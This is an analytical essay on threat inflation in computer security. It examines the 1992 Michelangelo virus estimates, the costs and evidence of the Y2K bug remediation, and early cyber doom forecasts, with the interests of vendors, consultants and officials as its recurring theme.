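# Threat inflation in the security industry and how far to discount security experts' warnings about AI

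## How security warnings are made, and the Michelangelo virus scare of 1992

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, more likely or nearer than the available evidence supports. Whether a warning was inflated depends on the evidence the speaker had at the time, so a well-supported warning can prove wrong without having been inflated, and an inflated one can happen to prove right. Some people inflate threats on purpose, but others do it honestly, because they deal with victims all day and assume that what they see is typical.

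The charge of threat inflation is old in computer security. Most customers cannot measure the danger themselves, so they rely on full-time specialists, most of whom earn their living from the threats they assess. Virus Bulletin (1992), a British trade journal, complained in its June editorial that at every crisis the antivirus industry "laughs itself all the way to the bank". The same editorial defended the profit motive, arguing that keeping a virus scanner up to date took hundreds of hours of work a month, which nobody would do unpaid. Later critics extended the complaint to governments and their contractors, under the label "cyber-industrial complex". The charge has returned with artificial intelligence, since the companies that build AI models are now among those warning of what the models could do to computer networks.

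### Who warns, and what they stand to gain

An interested source is a person or organization that gains if people believe the warning. An independent check is a test of the warning by someone who does not gain from either result. Almost everyone who issues security warnings is an interested source to some degree, but their interests differ, and most of these interests can give them reason to stay silent as well as to raise an alarm.

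| Who warns | What alarm can bring | What silence can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors of security products | Sales, licences, a better price when the company goes public | No awkward questions about threats their own product missed |
| Consultancies | Fees for audits, tests and clean-up work | The trust of clients who want their breaches kept private |
| Independent researchers | Reputation, job offers, rewards for reporting flaws | Peace with a manufacturer that might sue, or payment on condition of secrecy |
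| Officials | Budgets, legal powers, cover if an attack does come | No panic, and no blame for lapses on their watch |
| Investors | Profit on a bet that a share price will fall; growth in security firms they own | A steady price for their shares in the firm with the flaw |
| AI developers | A name for powerful models, a voice in regulation, customers for defensive tools | Quicker launches, fewer rules, less liability |

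Companies with the strongest reason to keep quiet about a threat usually issue no warnings. A manufacturer with a flaw in its product wants to protect its share price, and a firm that intruders have broken into wants to protect its reputation. *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992), a day-by-day record of news coverage compiled within a fortnight of the event, contains a small example. On 2 March 1992 the chip maker Intel stopped shipping a printing program after finding the virus on 839 packages. The next day Reuters reported Intel's shares fifty cents below their previous close of $65.75, and dealers attributed the dip to the news. The fall was less than one per cent, and Intel was also launching new chips that day, but even a fall that small could give a company a reason to keep quiet. Because victims hide their losses while vendors advertise the danger, the public record can understate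 or overstate a threat. Listing these motives does not settle how far they should lower belief in a warning, which is a question of probability.

### Four claims and a paradox

A security warning usually contains four claims. The existence claim is that a weakness or attack is real. The magnitude claim is how many people or machines it will affect, or how much harm it will do. The timing claim is when this will happen. The remedy claim is what somebody should buy, do or require.

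A warning's claims about a virus's existence, its prevalence and the remedy need separating because they rest on different evidence. Anyone competent who has a copy of the virus can take it apart and confirm that it does what the warning describes, but the copy doesn't show how many computers are infected. Finding that out requires measuring a population, which is slow and expensive, and at the height of a scare usually nobody has done it. Yet a sound claim that the virus exists makes the number printed beside it more believable. The money comes from selling the remedy, which can be good advice even when the number is nonsense.

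Warnings are hard to judge afterwards because of the prevention paradox, in which a warning can look false because people heeded it and averted the harm. If little happens on the predicted day, the danger may never have been large, or it may have been large and everybody took precautions. A forecaster who was wrong can therefore always claim that the warning prevented the harm. Other evidence can help distinguish the two cases. Someone may have measured the danger beforehand, people who cleaned up the problem may have recorded how much of it they found, and some people may have done nothing, in which case their losses show the harm that precautions could have prevented.

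### The virus and the number

Michelangelo was a small program that spread between IBM-compatible PCs on floppy disks. Graham Cluley, who worked at a British antivirus firm at the time, describes how it worked in *Memories of the Michelangelo virus* (2012). If a user left an infected disk in the drive overnight, the PC would try to start from it in the morning, and the virus would copy itself to the part of the hard disk that a PC reads first when it starts up. It would then infect every writable floppy the user put in. Any infected machine started on 6 March would have much of its hard disk overwritten. Roger Riordan, an Australian antivirus programmer, found the date in the code in 1991. Nothing in the virus refers to Michelangelo, but a friend of Riordan's who was born on 6 March told him that it was also the artist's birthday.

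In January 1992 the American PC maker Leading Edge turned out to have shipped up to 500 computers already infected with the virus. A software firm, Da Vinci Systems, then admitted to about 900 infected disks. According to Rosenberger's timeline, the news agency UPI put the virus's reach at "hundreds of thousands" of computers on 29 January, and Reuters put it at five million on 11 February. The five million figure came from John McAfee, who ran McAfee Associates, a leading maker of antivirus software in California.

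In *The Little Virus That Didn't*, the journalist George Smith reports that McAfee told him he had projected the number from a study that found the virus on 15 per cent of computers at 600 sites. McAfee also said that he had always given reporters a range, 50,000 to 5 million, and told them to take their pick. Smith mentions an estimate of more than 35 million computers in the United States, and 15 per cent of 35 million is 5.25 million, so the headline figure may be the study's percentage applied to the American total. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the figure was reported as a worldwide total.

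Projecting the 15 per cent onto all computers assumes that the 600 sites were typical, but sites that come to an antivirus firm's attention are likely to be those with a virus problem. In January, McAfee had also told UPI that Michelangelo made up 14 per cent of infection reports, counted by site, which is very different from 14 per cent of machines. If one PC in a hundred caught some virus in a year, and 14 per cent of those cases were Michelangelo, it would have infected 49,000 of 35 million machines, not five million. It is impossible to say whether McAfee's 15 per cent came from this kind of confusion, but the confusion was common. *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, by Kephart and White of IBM, found that the best-known industry surveys of the time confused the number of outbreaks with the number of infected machines, and in some cases infections by one virus with infections by all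 viruses.

People with no product to sell also produced frightening figures. Virus Bulletin's correspondent (1992) reported on a computer fair in Havana, where inspectors had found viruses on 19 of 214 hard disks and 56 of 1,110 floppies. Michelangelo accounted for 27 of those 75 cases, and he concluded that 6 March would be "a day of reckoning worldwide". If Michelangelo made up the same share of the hard-disk cases, about 3 per cent of the hard disks had it. Applied to the world's roughly 100 million PCs, that rate gives three million infections. But Cuba, with some 30,000 computers and a history of virus epidemics, was a very poor sample. Klaus Brunnstein, a professor at Hamburg whose university gave its removal tool away, went further than McAfee. Reuters reported on 3 March that he estimated the virus had infected 15 per cent of PCs in Germany and a quarter of those in the United States.

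Some people in the industry played down the threat. Charles Rutstein, a researcher at a for-profit security association, told reporters early on to expect no more than 10,000 infected computers worldwide, and considered even McAfee's lower figure of 50,000 an exaggeration. Alan Solomon, an antivirus vendor and Cluley's employer, thought the threat was real but massively overhyped. Peter Tippett, who chaired another antivirus company, told the Associated Press two days before the trigger date that a user was more likely to spill coffee on the keyboard than to catch the virus. So people with a financial interest in the threat did not always raise the alarm, although reporters had mostly gone to McAfee.

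### What McAfee stood to gain

McAfee had a strong financial interest in the scare. Smith reports that McAfee Associates had sold more than 7 million copies of its scanner and expected revenues of over $20 million that year. Quittner (1992) adds in *Software Hard Sell*, a New York Newsday investigation from a month after the scare, that the company had just taken $10 million from venture capitalists who, by McAfee's own account, were waiting to sell stock to the public. News stories often introduced him as chairman of the Computer Virus Industry Association, a neutral-sounding body that he had founded. The head of a rival software association told Quittner that McAfee's group was nothing more than McAfee. McAfee denied that it was a front but conceded that it depended on his company for much of its virus data, so it could not provide an independent check on the five million figure.

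Antivirus sales did rise. Egghead, a large American software retailer, told Quittner that its antivirus sales were up 3,000 per cent, and an executive in charge of the competing Norton product reported a fivefold increase. According to Cluley, McAfee Associates went public that October and raised $42 million.

McAfee denied all of it at the time. He told Smith that he had never contacted a reporter or sent out a press release, and that people had simply started calling. He also said the coverage had cost him money, because his software was shareware, which users could copy freely and pay for later, and thousands of people who had not paid wanted help. He may well not have sought publicity, since none of the accounts mentions him calling a newsroom. (Martin Tibor, a data-recovery consultant, did call reporters, and admitted that he partly hoped for business. He got one client.) But McAfee's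 claim that he lost money is hard to reconcile with what he wrote later. In a 2000 email, which appears in Columbia University Press' *The Strange Journey of John McAfee*, he boasted that business had grown tenfold in the two months after the stories and that revenues were fifty times greater six months on. These figures are themselves hard to believe. If fifty-fold growth had brought him to a rate of $20 million a year, he would have started from $400,000, yet his sales agent told Quittner that more than 300 large companies held licences at $3,250 or more each, which comes to nearly $1 million. Even if he exaggerated the growth, he probably did not lose money.

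The best defence of McAfee comes from Aryeh Goretsky, who worked closely with him from 1989 to 1995. In his recollection, retold in Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee & Michelangelo*, a reporter asked for an estimate and McAfee answered that he did not know, that it could be 5,000 or five million, and that there were no data to tell. The press then turned "as many as five million" into "five million". Goretsky's lower bound is a tenth of the one McAfee gave Smith, a discrepancy one would expect of memory, but in both versions the press kept only the top of a very wide range. That complaint is fair, but it does not cover 2 March, when, by Rosenberger's record, McAfee said on American breakfast television that "there are over a million systems infected now", with no range and no hint that he was estimating. The claim that there were no data also conflicts with the projection from 600 sites.

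### What happened on 6 March

Michelangelo did very little damage. The Associated Press and USA Today looked for victims and found a few thousand worldwide. That total included 2,400 machines at the New Jersey Institute of Technology because of a newspaper's mistake. The institute had 400 machines with any virus, and few of those had Michelangelo. AT&T lost data on two of its about 250,000 PCs. If five million of the world's 100 million PCs had carried the virus, AT&T's proportionate share would have been 12,500 infected PCs.

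McAfee now estimated that the virus had hit 10,000 machines, the same as Rutstein's figure and one five-hundredth of the headline number. He counted the victims who called him and guessed that they were 5 per cent of the total, which implies about 500 calls. If half of all victims had called, the total would have been 1,000; if one in a hundred had called, it would have been 50,000. Solomon's estimate was similar, at 5,000 to 10,000, but the Infosecurity writer who reports it does not know how Solomon reached it. Cluley recalls only a few dozen reports at Solomon's firm, and doubts some of those because anyone whose computer failed that day was going to blame the virus.

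The obvious reply is that the publicity prevented worse damage, and McAfee made that argument the same day. A computer manager for the state of California also thought there would have been serious problems without the hype. Virus Bulletin later called the story "undeniably hyped", but in the same article credited press releases and a Scotland Yard press conference with saving "an untold volume of data". Its March issue, written before the virus was due to strike, had already predicted that the rush to scan would limit the damage. People did scan, and Symantec, the maker of Norton, counted more than 250,000 users who had obtained its free removal tool.

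The argument can be tested, because the precautions left a record. Since before the scare, IBM's virus laboratory had been logging every virus incident in a fixed population of several hundred thousand corporate PCs. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports that incidents reached unprecedented levels in the two weeks before 6 March, because everyone was looking. They mostly found other viruses. Stoned, the most common at the time, turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo. The laboratory's chart of Michelangelo incidents has a scale that stops at 0.4 per 1,000 PCs in a fortnight, and Kephart and White put the average incident in that population at 1.6 PCs in 1991. Michelangelo was therefore on fewer than one PC in 1,000, even when people were searching hardest. Five million infected PCs would have meant about 50 in 1,000.

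These were well-defended corporate machines, and homes, universities and small firms must have been worse off, some perhaps as badly as Havana. But if five million machines had been infected and only 10,000 lost data, 499 of every 500 infected machines would have had to escape. Some did escape because a bug kept the virus from going off on most older XT-type PCs, though few businesses still used those. Removing the virus beforehand cannot plausibly account for the rest. White and colleagues had estimated at the time that on 6 March the virus would destroy the data on about as many machines as would lose their hard disks to ordinary hardware failure. IBM was not fully independent, because it sold a virus scanner as well as PCs, but a scare would have helped its scanner business, which makes the finding more credible. The laboratory also found that the scare had a real benefit, because the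 scanning cleared out viruses of every kind and reported incidents fell for a few months afterwards.

### Which claims held

The warnings were right that the virus existed. Virus Bulletin (1992) had published an analysis of the code in January, and the infected shipments proved that the virus was in circulation. The warnings were also right about the timing, since the date was written into the program, although the virus struck on 5 March on some computers whose clocks ignored the leap day. The predicted scale was several hundred times too high, and even the bottom of McAfee's range was five times his own later estimate.

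The claim about the remedy was partly right. Checking a PC before 6 March was sensible, and a free tool gave all the protection needed against this virus. Many people instead bought a full antivirus package, which White and colleagues thought cost too much for the risk, though it would at least find the more common viruses. Some of the free advice was harmful. One magazine reportedly told readers to set their clocks forward to 6 March to see whether they had the virus, which destroyed the data of at least three readers who did.

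A year later, Stanford University News Service's *Michelangelo virus due to strike again March 6* described the danger more soberly, telling staff that there was a "small chance" their computers had the virus and that the risk of damage was relatively low because the date fell on a Saturday. The antivirus industry lost trust over its larger number. Virus Bulletin's *The Real Virus Problem* (1993) reported that by the end of that year people took any prediction from within the industry to be self-serving at best. Michelangelo continued to hit a few computers each March, and the Infosecurity writer suspects that some of their owners had gone without antivirus software because they had read that the whole thing was hype.

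## The year 2000 bug

Seven years after Michelangelo, another warning tied to a date persuaded governments and companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. For decades programmers had written years with two digits. As 2000 approached, consultants, officials and journalists warned that computers would misread the new year and fail, perhaps all at once. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. The bug needed no attacker, so it was not a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. But many of the people who warned about it sold the fixes, and their warnings contained the same four claims as any security warning. The prevention paradox is also hardest to resolve here, because the people who feared the bug spent so much on removing it.

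### How the fault worked

Storing years as two digits made sense at first. In the 1960s, data often sat on punched cards with 80 columns, and storage was expensive (Thomas 2017, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*). Programmers kept the habit partly for compatibility and partly because few expected their programs to last until the end of the century. Martyn Thomas had led Deloitte's international year 2000 services, so he knew the problem well and had also earned money from it.

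The bug affected programs that stored years as two digits and subtracted one from another. To find the age of a child born in 1995, such a program calculated 99 − 95 = 4 in 1999, which was right, but 00 − 95 = −95 in 2000, when the right answer was 5. Payroll software at the German Opera in Berlin treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old, presumably because it ignored the minus sign, and denied the parents a family subsidy. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for one film, which works out at $2.50 a day for 100 years.

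Programmers had two main ways to repair the code. They could rewrite every year with four digits, which was thorough but expensive. Or they could use "windowing", which left the dates alone and made the program read 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019 and all other years as 1920 to 1999. Windowing was cheaper, but it only postponed the problem, in this example until 2020.

Anyone could check that the fault existed by setting a computer's clock forward, as Chrysler did at an assembly plant in 1997. When the clocks passed midnight on 31 December 1999, the security system let nobody in or out, and the time clocks stopped, so Chrysler could not have calculated its employees' pay.

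### From payroll programs to lifts

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) gives the fullest account of how people stretched a sound claim about old business software. John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, had been one of Australia's few public sceptics before 2000. He observes that people extended a plausible claim about mainframes, the large central computers on which banks and governments ran COBOL programs, to personal computers and then to electronic devices of every kind. In 1998 a House of Commons Library briefing listed lifts, vehicles, vending machines, fax machines and safes among the things that the bug might affect.

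These devices all contained an embedded system, a small computer that controls the machine it is in. An embedded system fails dangerously only if it keeps a date, mishandles the year 2000 and does something important with the result. A lift may keep dates to schedule its maintenance without needing them to move between floors. Most of the quoted figures did not reflect these conditions. In 1998 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, repeated an expert estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of embedded systems would fail, out of as many as 25 billion chips, which would make 250 to 750 million failures. According to Thomas, a British government campaign used a figure of 7 billion systems and a 5 per cent failure rate in compliance tests, which gives 350 million failures. But under the British standard of 1997, storing a year ambiguously was enough to break the rules, so a device that failed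 a test might still have kept working.

The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, the small computers that run production lines, and found that about 10 per cent used dates in some way. Of those 83, 4 per cent had a fault that would matter in 2000, which is three controllers, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Kraft still had good reason to look for them, because it would have had to destroy any food it could not show was properly cooked.

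The estimated failure rate for embedded chips in general fell much further. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, recorded that experts projected a rate of 2 to 3 per cent in late 1998 and early 1999, and that tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent. The earlier figure was therefore 2,000 to 3,000 times too high, a larger error than the one in the Michelangelo headline. By the time it was corrected, most organisations had already paid for their checks.

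Quiggin thinks a little reasoning would have exposed the error sooner. Changing a device's battery usually resets its date, so any device that needed the right date to work would already have been failing all the time. This is persuasive as a general rule, but there are exceptions. Thomas cites an aluminium plant whose control system subtracted the number of days already counted from 366. On 31 December 1996, the last day of a leap year, it got zero where it expected a positive number and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. Engineers did sometimes build machines that depended on the date, but rarely, and the fault in this one appeared before 2000.

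### What it cost and who earned the money

Writers usually put the worldwide cost at between US$300 billion and US$500 billion. The figures come from people with different methods and interests.

| Estimate | Covers | Who produced it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US$300–600 billion | World | Gartner, a research and consulting firm | Made before most of the work, by a firm that sold advice on it |
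| US$297 billion, later US$320 billion | World | IDC, a market research firm | Depends on what companies chose to count |
| US$500 billion | World | A Newsweek journalist | The Senate committee, which cites it, gives no method |
| US$100 billion | United States | Commerce Department | May include purchases that firms only brought forward |
| A$12 billion | Australia | A government press release | Quiggin suspects that it is too high |

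Tech Monitor reported that IDC's US$297 billion covered 1995 to 2001 and came to 2.9 per cent of IT budgets. ESJ's *The Y2K Drain* (1999), a column in an American computing magazine, put the American share at US$122 billion. There was no agreed way to count the spending. The Senate committee found that many organisations estimated a dollar for each line of code, while Thomas says that automated tools eventually brought the real price down to a few pennies. He calls the worldwide total "not well evidenced", although his own trade did much of the work. Quiggin doubts the Australian total because the federal government, which was more systematic than most, budgeted only A$544 million for its own programme, and the whole country would have had to spend 22 times as much for the total to be right.

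The money went to consultancies, to makers of code-scanning software and to COBOL programmers who came out of retirement for high pay. Deloitte hired an aircraft hangar to house the consultants on a single job for General Motors in Europe. Slate reported in 2009 that Indian outsourcing firms, including Infosys and Wipro, had booked billions in repair work and kept their American clients afterwards. Equipment makers also did well, and Thomas says that many suppliers forced customers into needless upgrades and that some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. Those suppliers were exaggerating what customers needed to buy in order to profit. Thomas's accusation carries weight because he defends the repair effort.

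### Quiggin's case

Quiggin argued in the Australian press in September 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble, so his view does not rest on hindsight alone. He begins with the fact that computers were already unreliable. Organisations knew how to cope when a system gave a wrong answer, and engineers built safety equipment to fail safely, like a level crossing whose gates drop when the power fails. Dates had always caused mistakes. Every leap year must have caused errors, yet none had been serious enough to make the news.

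Quiggin's second step concerns timing. Accounting and payroll programs work with future dates, and for many organisations the 2000 financial year began during 1999. If the fault was dangerous, it should have caused some damage that year. Gartner had reportedly said that 35 per cent of failures would occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

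He then compares those who prepared with those who did not. Italy's official year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and its head thought only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. In November the British group Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Neither country suffered noticeably. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing reopened in January with few or no problems.

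From this he concludes that most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", which means waiting to see what breaks and then repairing it. He makes an exception for critical systems that must run without a pause. Checking a system is worthwhile when p × d is greater than c, where c is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the system has the fault, and d is the extra damage if the fault appears in use rather than in a test. At Kraft's rate of three faults in 832 controllers, d would have to be about 277 times c. A failure in a food factory might do that much damage. Quiggin sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, he recalls that the precautions recommended there extended to the microwave ovens.

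The step about 1999 needs correcting. In Computerworld's *Y2K failures to increase soon, says Gartner* (1999), a Gartner vice-president predicted that 25 per cent of failures would come before 1 January, 8 per cent within two weeks of it and 55 per cent during 2000. On those figures, three-quarters of failures were still to come when 1999 ended. Failures were already common, however. ESJ's *The Y2K Bug Has Already Struck En Masse* (1999) reported a survey by the consultancy Cap Gemini in which 75 per cent of the largest American companies had already had one. But only 2 per cent reported business disruptions, according to ESJ's *62% of Major Firms Doubt Full Year 2000 Compliance* (1999). This low figure is fairly credible because Cap Gemini sold repair services and had nothing to gain from understating the harm. It supports Quiggin on the consequences, but these companies had been repairing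 their systems for years, so their experience doesn't show what happens to companies that wait.

### Four replies

Defenders of the spending say that unprepared countries benefited from the work of prepared ones. One argues in The Conversation that suppliers issued software patches worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) describes how this happened in Italy. Stuart Umpleby, a systems scientist at George Washington University, learned of it at a conference of year 2000 managers in January 2000. When Italy's coordinator began calling the main utilities, they told him that they had already dealt with the problem. Multinational companies had been working with them, and nobody had told the government. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power grids, water networks and gas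 pipelines, so a few repairs could fix systems in many places.

Quiggin gives two answers to the argument that late starters borrowed the early starters' findings. The first is that borrowing makes no sense if each device needed its own detailed check. Umpleby's account largely answers this, because the early starters published which models were faulty and the late starters replaced only those. Quiggin's second answer is better: if using other countries' findings was so cheap, Australia should have done it too, even though some country had to go first.

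Italy also did more than he suggests. According to IDC figures that Thomas reproduces, it spent US$2.5 billion in 1999, or US$97 per telephone line, compared with US$195 per line in the United States. Telephone lines are a crude measure of how computerised a country is, and the United States had done much of its work before 1999, so the real gap was probably wider. Even so, Italy is not an example of a country that did nothing.

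A second defence is that the unprepared countries depended less on computers. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, made this point in an interview with the government's Office of International Information Programs (2000). Quiggin accepts it for very poor countries but calls it "absurd" for Italy. He adds that among countries with many computers, the bug should have been worst in those that still relied on 1970s code. Both are right about the countries they have in mind. Umpleby reports that operators in Russia and Ukraine ran fossil-fuel power stations by hand where the automatic systems had faults, so the lack of serious disruption there is weak evidence of what would have happened in New York without preparation.

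In Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug 'hype tax', claim researchers*, John Gantz of IDC said his firm had looked at Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam to see what would have happened elsewhere with less preparation. In Barton's *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*, Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, objected that those economies relied much less on technology. This objection weakens IDC's estimate of waste more than it weakens Quiggin's argument.

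Defenders also say, correctly, that many systems did fail and that people repaired them without telling anyone. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Australia and Britain, reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. But as Quiggin points out, an organisation that repairs a failure so quickly that the public never hears of it has carried out his policy of fixing on failure. That policy works for faults that people notice, but it is a poor one for a program whose mistakes look like ordinary answers. In nine British hospitals, software called PathLAN miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth from January 2000, and more than 150 women received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. Some who should have been classed as high-risk were told they needed no more tests. The error came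 to light only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

The best evidence in favour of the repairs comes from tests. Besides Chrysler's plant, Thomas lists a Swedish nuclear reactor whose computers shut it down when engineers set the date to 1 January 2000, British anti-aircraft missiles that would not have fired, and faults in a tenth of Visa's card machines. Some of his cases are second-hand, and one came from his own consultants. Others come from organisations admitting faults in their own equipment, which they had little reason to exaggerate. The tests don't show how much harm the faults would have done. The Swedish reactor went into a safe state, as Quiggin would have expected, and its owners would have lost electricity and money.

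In a comment under Quiggin's blog post, a former developer of laboratory software described finding faults that would have affected a company serving millions of patients in Queensland. Laboratory samples spoil, and a backlog quickly becomes dangerous. Quiggin replied that for large organisations with critical systems that needed correct dates, the bug was "a big deal" and the repairs a success. He still maintains that the same approach wasted a lot of money for everyone else. This position is close to what the evidence supports, and it is narrower than his 2005 claim that most of the spending was wasted. Large organisations did most of the spending, and it is unknown how much of it went on critical systems.

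### Why so few people objected

Many people who thought the scare was overblown blamed consultants, an explanation Quiggin mostly rejects. Economists who study lobbying expect small groups to push through policies that benefit them greatly and cost everyone else a little. By the late 1990s a substantial group did profit from the repairs, but Quiggin thinks it amplified an existing fear and did little lobbying.

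Even so, the threat was considerably amplified. At a Senate hearing in October 1998, published as *Small Businesses to Global Corporations* (1999), the committee's chairman announced new research from Gartner, a firm that sold advice. It predicted that 66 per cent of companies in critical industries such as health care and food processing would probably suffer at least one failure of a critical system, and that half the companies in important trading partners such as Germany and Japan would have similar trouble. The chairman also passed on a witness's warning that 700,000 small firms risked closing or severe damage. Four months later the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) told colleagues that it could not predict what would happen because the data did not exist. Gartner's percentages were therefore more precise than the available data could support.

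Quiggin puts more weight on blame. He asks what a manager inside an ordinary organisation stood to gain or lose by speaking up.

| The manager's advice | If the bug proved serious | If the bug proved mild |
|---|---|---|
| Check and repair everything | Credit for the repairs | Credit again, since the quiet seems to prove that the repairs worked |
| Fix on failure | Blame, and perhaps a lawsuit | A modest saving and little thanks |

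Those who urged full precautions risked almost nothing if they were wrong, while sceptics bore the whole risk of being wrong and shared the benefit of being right with everybody. The threat of litigation made this imbalance worse, especially in the United States, where Quiggin thinks juries have little sympathy for companies that ignore a known risk. Because jurors could easily understand the bug and a complete repair was possible, if expensive, a company that knowingly waited and whose systems then failed would have had a very weak defence.

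Some testimony from inside organisations fits this account. Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* quotes an IT manager who was reprimanded for telling senior colleagues that they were overspending on a consultancy's advice, and who then went back to writing contingency plans. Umpleby describes the manager of a large British project who believed that the effects would be small but kept this from his worried superiors, because he needed their commitment to get the changes made. Thomas reports that audit firms warned clients that auditors could not approve their accounts until the clients had certified their critical systems. Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, writes in *Y2K aftermath* that he knows of no major organisation that scaled its project down as it learned more, and he offers this as evidence that the fear was reasonable. But the estimated failure rate for embedded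 chips fell more than a thousandfold during 1999, and if nobody cut back, managers were probably not reassessing the danger.

The litigation part of the theory is less secure. Quiggin uses it to explain why the panic was, as he sees it, confined to English-speaking countries. The Senate committee mentions analysts who believed that Denmark and the Netherlands spent as much per head as the United States, and neither has a comparable habit of suing. Congress also passed a law in July 1999 to discourage frivolous year 2000 lawsuits, though by then much of the money had been spent. Fear of blame from superiors, auditors and customers was probably more widespread than fear of lawsuits.

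The consultancy profits from producing an alarming number, and a manager who fears blame has no reason to question it. A warning can therefore be repeated by many people who have nothing to sell without any of them correcting it. Several officials repeating Gartner's percentages would not have amounted to several independent checks.

### The study that nobody did

Estimates of the waste range from almost nothing to most of the money. The Senate committee judged all the spending necessary. Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who had worked on the preparations, gave Slate a guess that 80 to 90 per cent was well spent. IDC put the overspending at US$66 billion to US$76 billion, between a fifth and a quarter of its worldwide total of US$320 billion. The overspending comprised US$40 billion to US$50 billion in unnecessary repairs, about US$20 billion in contingency planning and US$6.5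 billion in pay for extra staff over the New Year.

Kappelman replied that this was less than the normal waste on IT projects. *Execs back Y2K spending all the way* (Hoffman and King, 2000) reports his argument that about 25 per cent of such projects deliver nothing, and that 25 per cent of the worldwide spending would be US$71 billion, far more than the US$41 billion at the top of IDC's range. But he was comparing an American overspend with worldwide spending. The overspend was between 23 and 31 per cent of IDC's American total of US$134 billion, which is about as much waste as he considered normal, or somewhat more.

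Guenier and Logan both compare the spending to fire insurance, which nobody regrets buying just because the house did not burn down. An unburned house does not prove that the premium was wasted, but a careful owner would want to know before buying how often such houses burn and what the policy costs. For most systems, nobody had good figures for how likely they were to fail. Guenier concedes that companies perhaps spent too much.

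No government carried out a serious cost-benefit study afterwards. Australia's account of its programme ran to 17 pages, which Quiggin says would have been unacceptable even as a minor local council's annual report. The final report of the US President's Council had about 30 pages, mostly on the council's own activities. Slate found in 2009 that no government, company or university had studied the question since, and Quiggin still knew of no serious evaluation when he wrote a post 25 years after the event. His 2005 paper comes closest, but it is an argument based on published reports, with no new data on costs or failures.

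A proper study would have compared similar organisations that prepared to different degrees, and counted the failures that each repaired in private. The managers at Umpleby's conference did sort the known failures by severity: 80 per cent were insignificant, 16 per cent were brief interruptions and 4 per cent were significant. Umpleby gives no total, so readers cannot tell from these percentages how many significant failures there were or who suffered them. The Senate committee could have demanded such figures, but it published its final report and disbanded on 29 February 2000. Gartner had forecast that failures would peak in the middle of that year.

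## Cyber doom forecasts and the trillion-dollar cybercrime figure

The warnings about Michelangelo and the year 2000 were tied to a specific day, so anyone could check them afterwards. Cyber doom forecasts, which predict that computer attacks will cause a society-wide catastrophe, seldom include even a year, so people can repeat them for decades without being proved wrong. The security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, and twenty years later Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, told Congress that a cyberattack could well be the next Pearl Harbor.

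From 2009, American officials often paired these forecasts with the claim that cybercrime already cost the world a trillion dollars a year. They used both to argue for new laws and bigger budgets.

### The case against the forecasters

In *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake described what an enemy state could do to the United States in fifteen minutes. Refineries explode, chemical plants release chlorine, trains derail, the power fails nationwide and several thousand people die. They wrote that these were "not hypotheticals". Clarke had advised the White House on cybersecurity and had warned two presidents about al-Qaeda before the attacks of 2001, which gave him considerable credibility with reviewers.

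Cyber doom forecasts were one of the main targets of *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), by Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins of the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University. The paper's argument rests on a comparison with the months before the Iraq war. In 2002 American officials claimed, on evidence that outsiders could not check, that Saddam Hussein was close to building nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported, from anonymous officials, that Iraq had sought aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, although government experts had already judged the tubes unsuitable. Vice-President Cheney then cited the newspaper on television to support the claim.

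They found the same circular sourcing in the reporting on electricity. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal, again citing anonymous intelligence officials, reported that Chinese and Russian spies had penetrated the American power grid. Three months later the chairwoman of a House subcommittee quoted the article at a hearing. The Journal also cited a CIA official's statement that hackers had caused blackouts abroad, and Clarke and Knake relied on the same official to claim that criminals had blacked out part of Brazil in 2007. The utility, the grid operator and the regulator each investigated that power cut and blamed soot and dust on transmission-line insulators. Clarke and Knake also suggested that a computer worm had contributed to the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, although the official investigation had ruled that out six years before their book appeared.

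The remaining evidence that could be checked was mostly denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of hijacked computers flood a website with requests until it stops responding. Attackers had done this to Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. Clarke and Knake admitted that the technique was primitive, and suggested that nothing worse had happened because Russia was saving its best weapons for a war with NATO. This may have been true, but anyone who accepts the reasoning can no longer treat years without a serious attack as evidence against the threat.

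Brito and Watkins make a similar complaint about big numbers. A commission convened by CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2008 that outsiders probed Pentagon computers hundreds of thousands of times a day, and a Pentagon official later put the number at 360 million. The two figures probably differ because they were counted differently. A probe only checks for a way in, so neither figure measures how many intruders got in.

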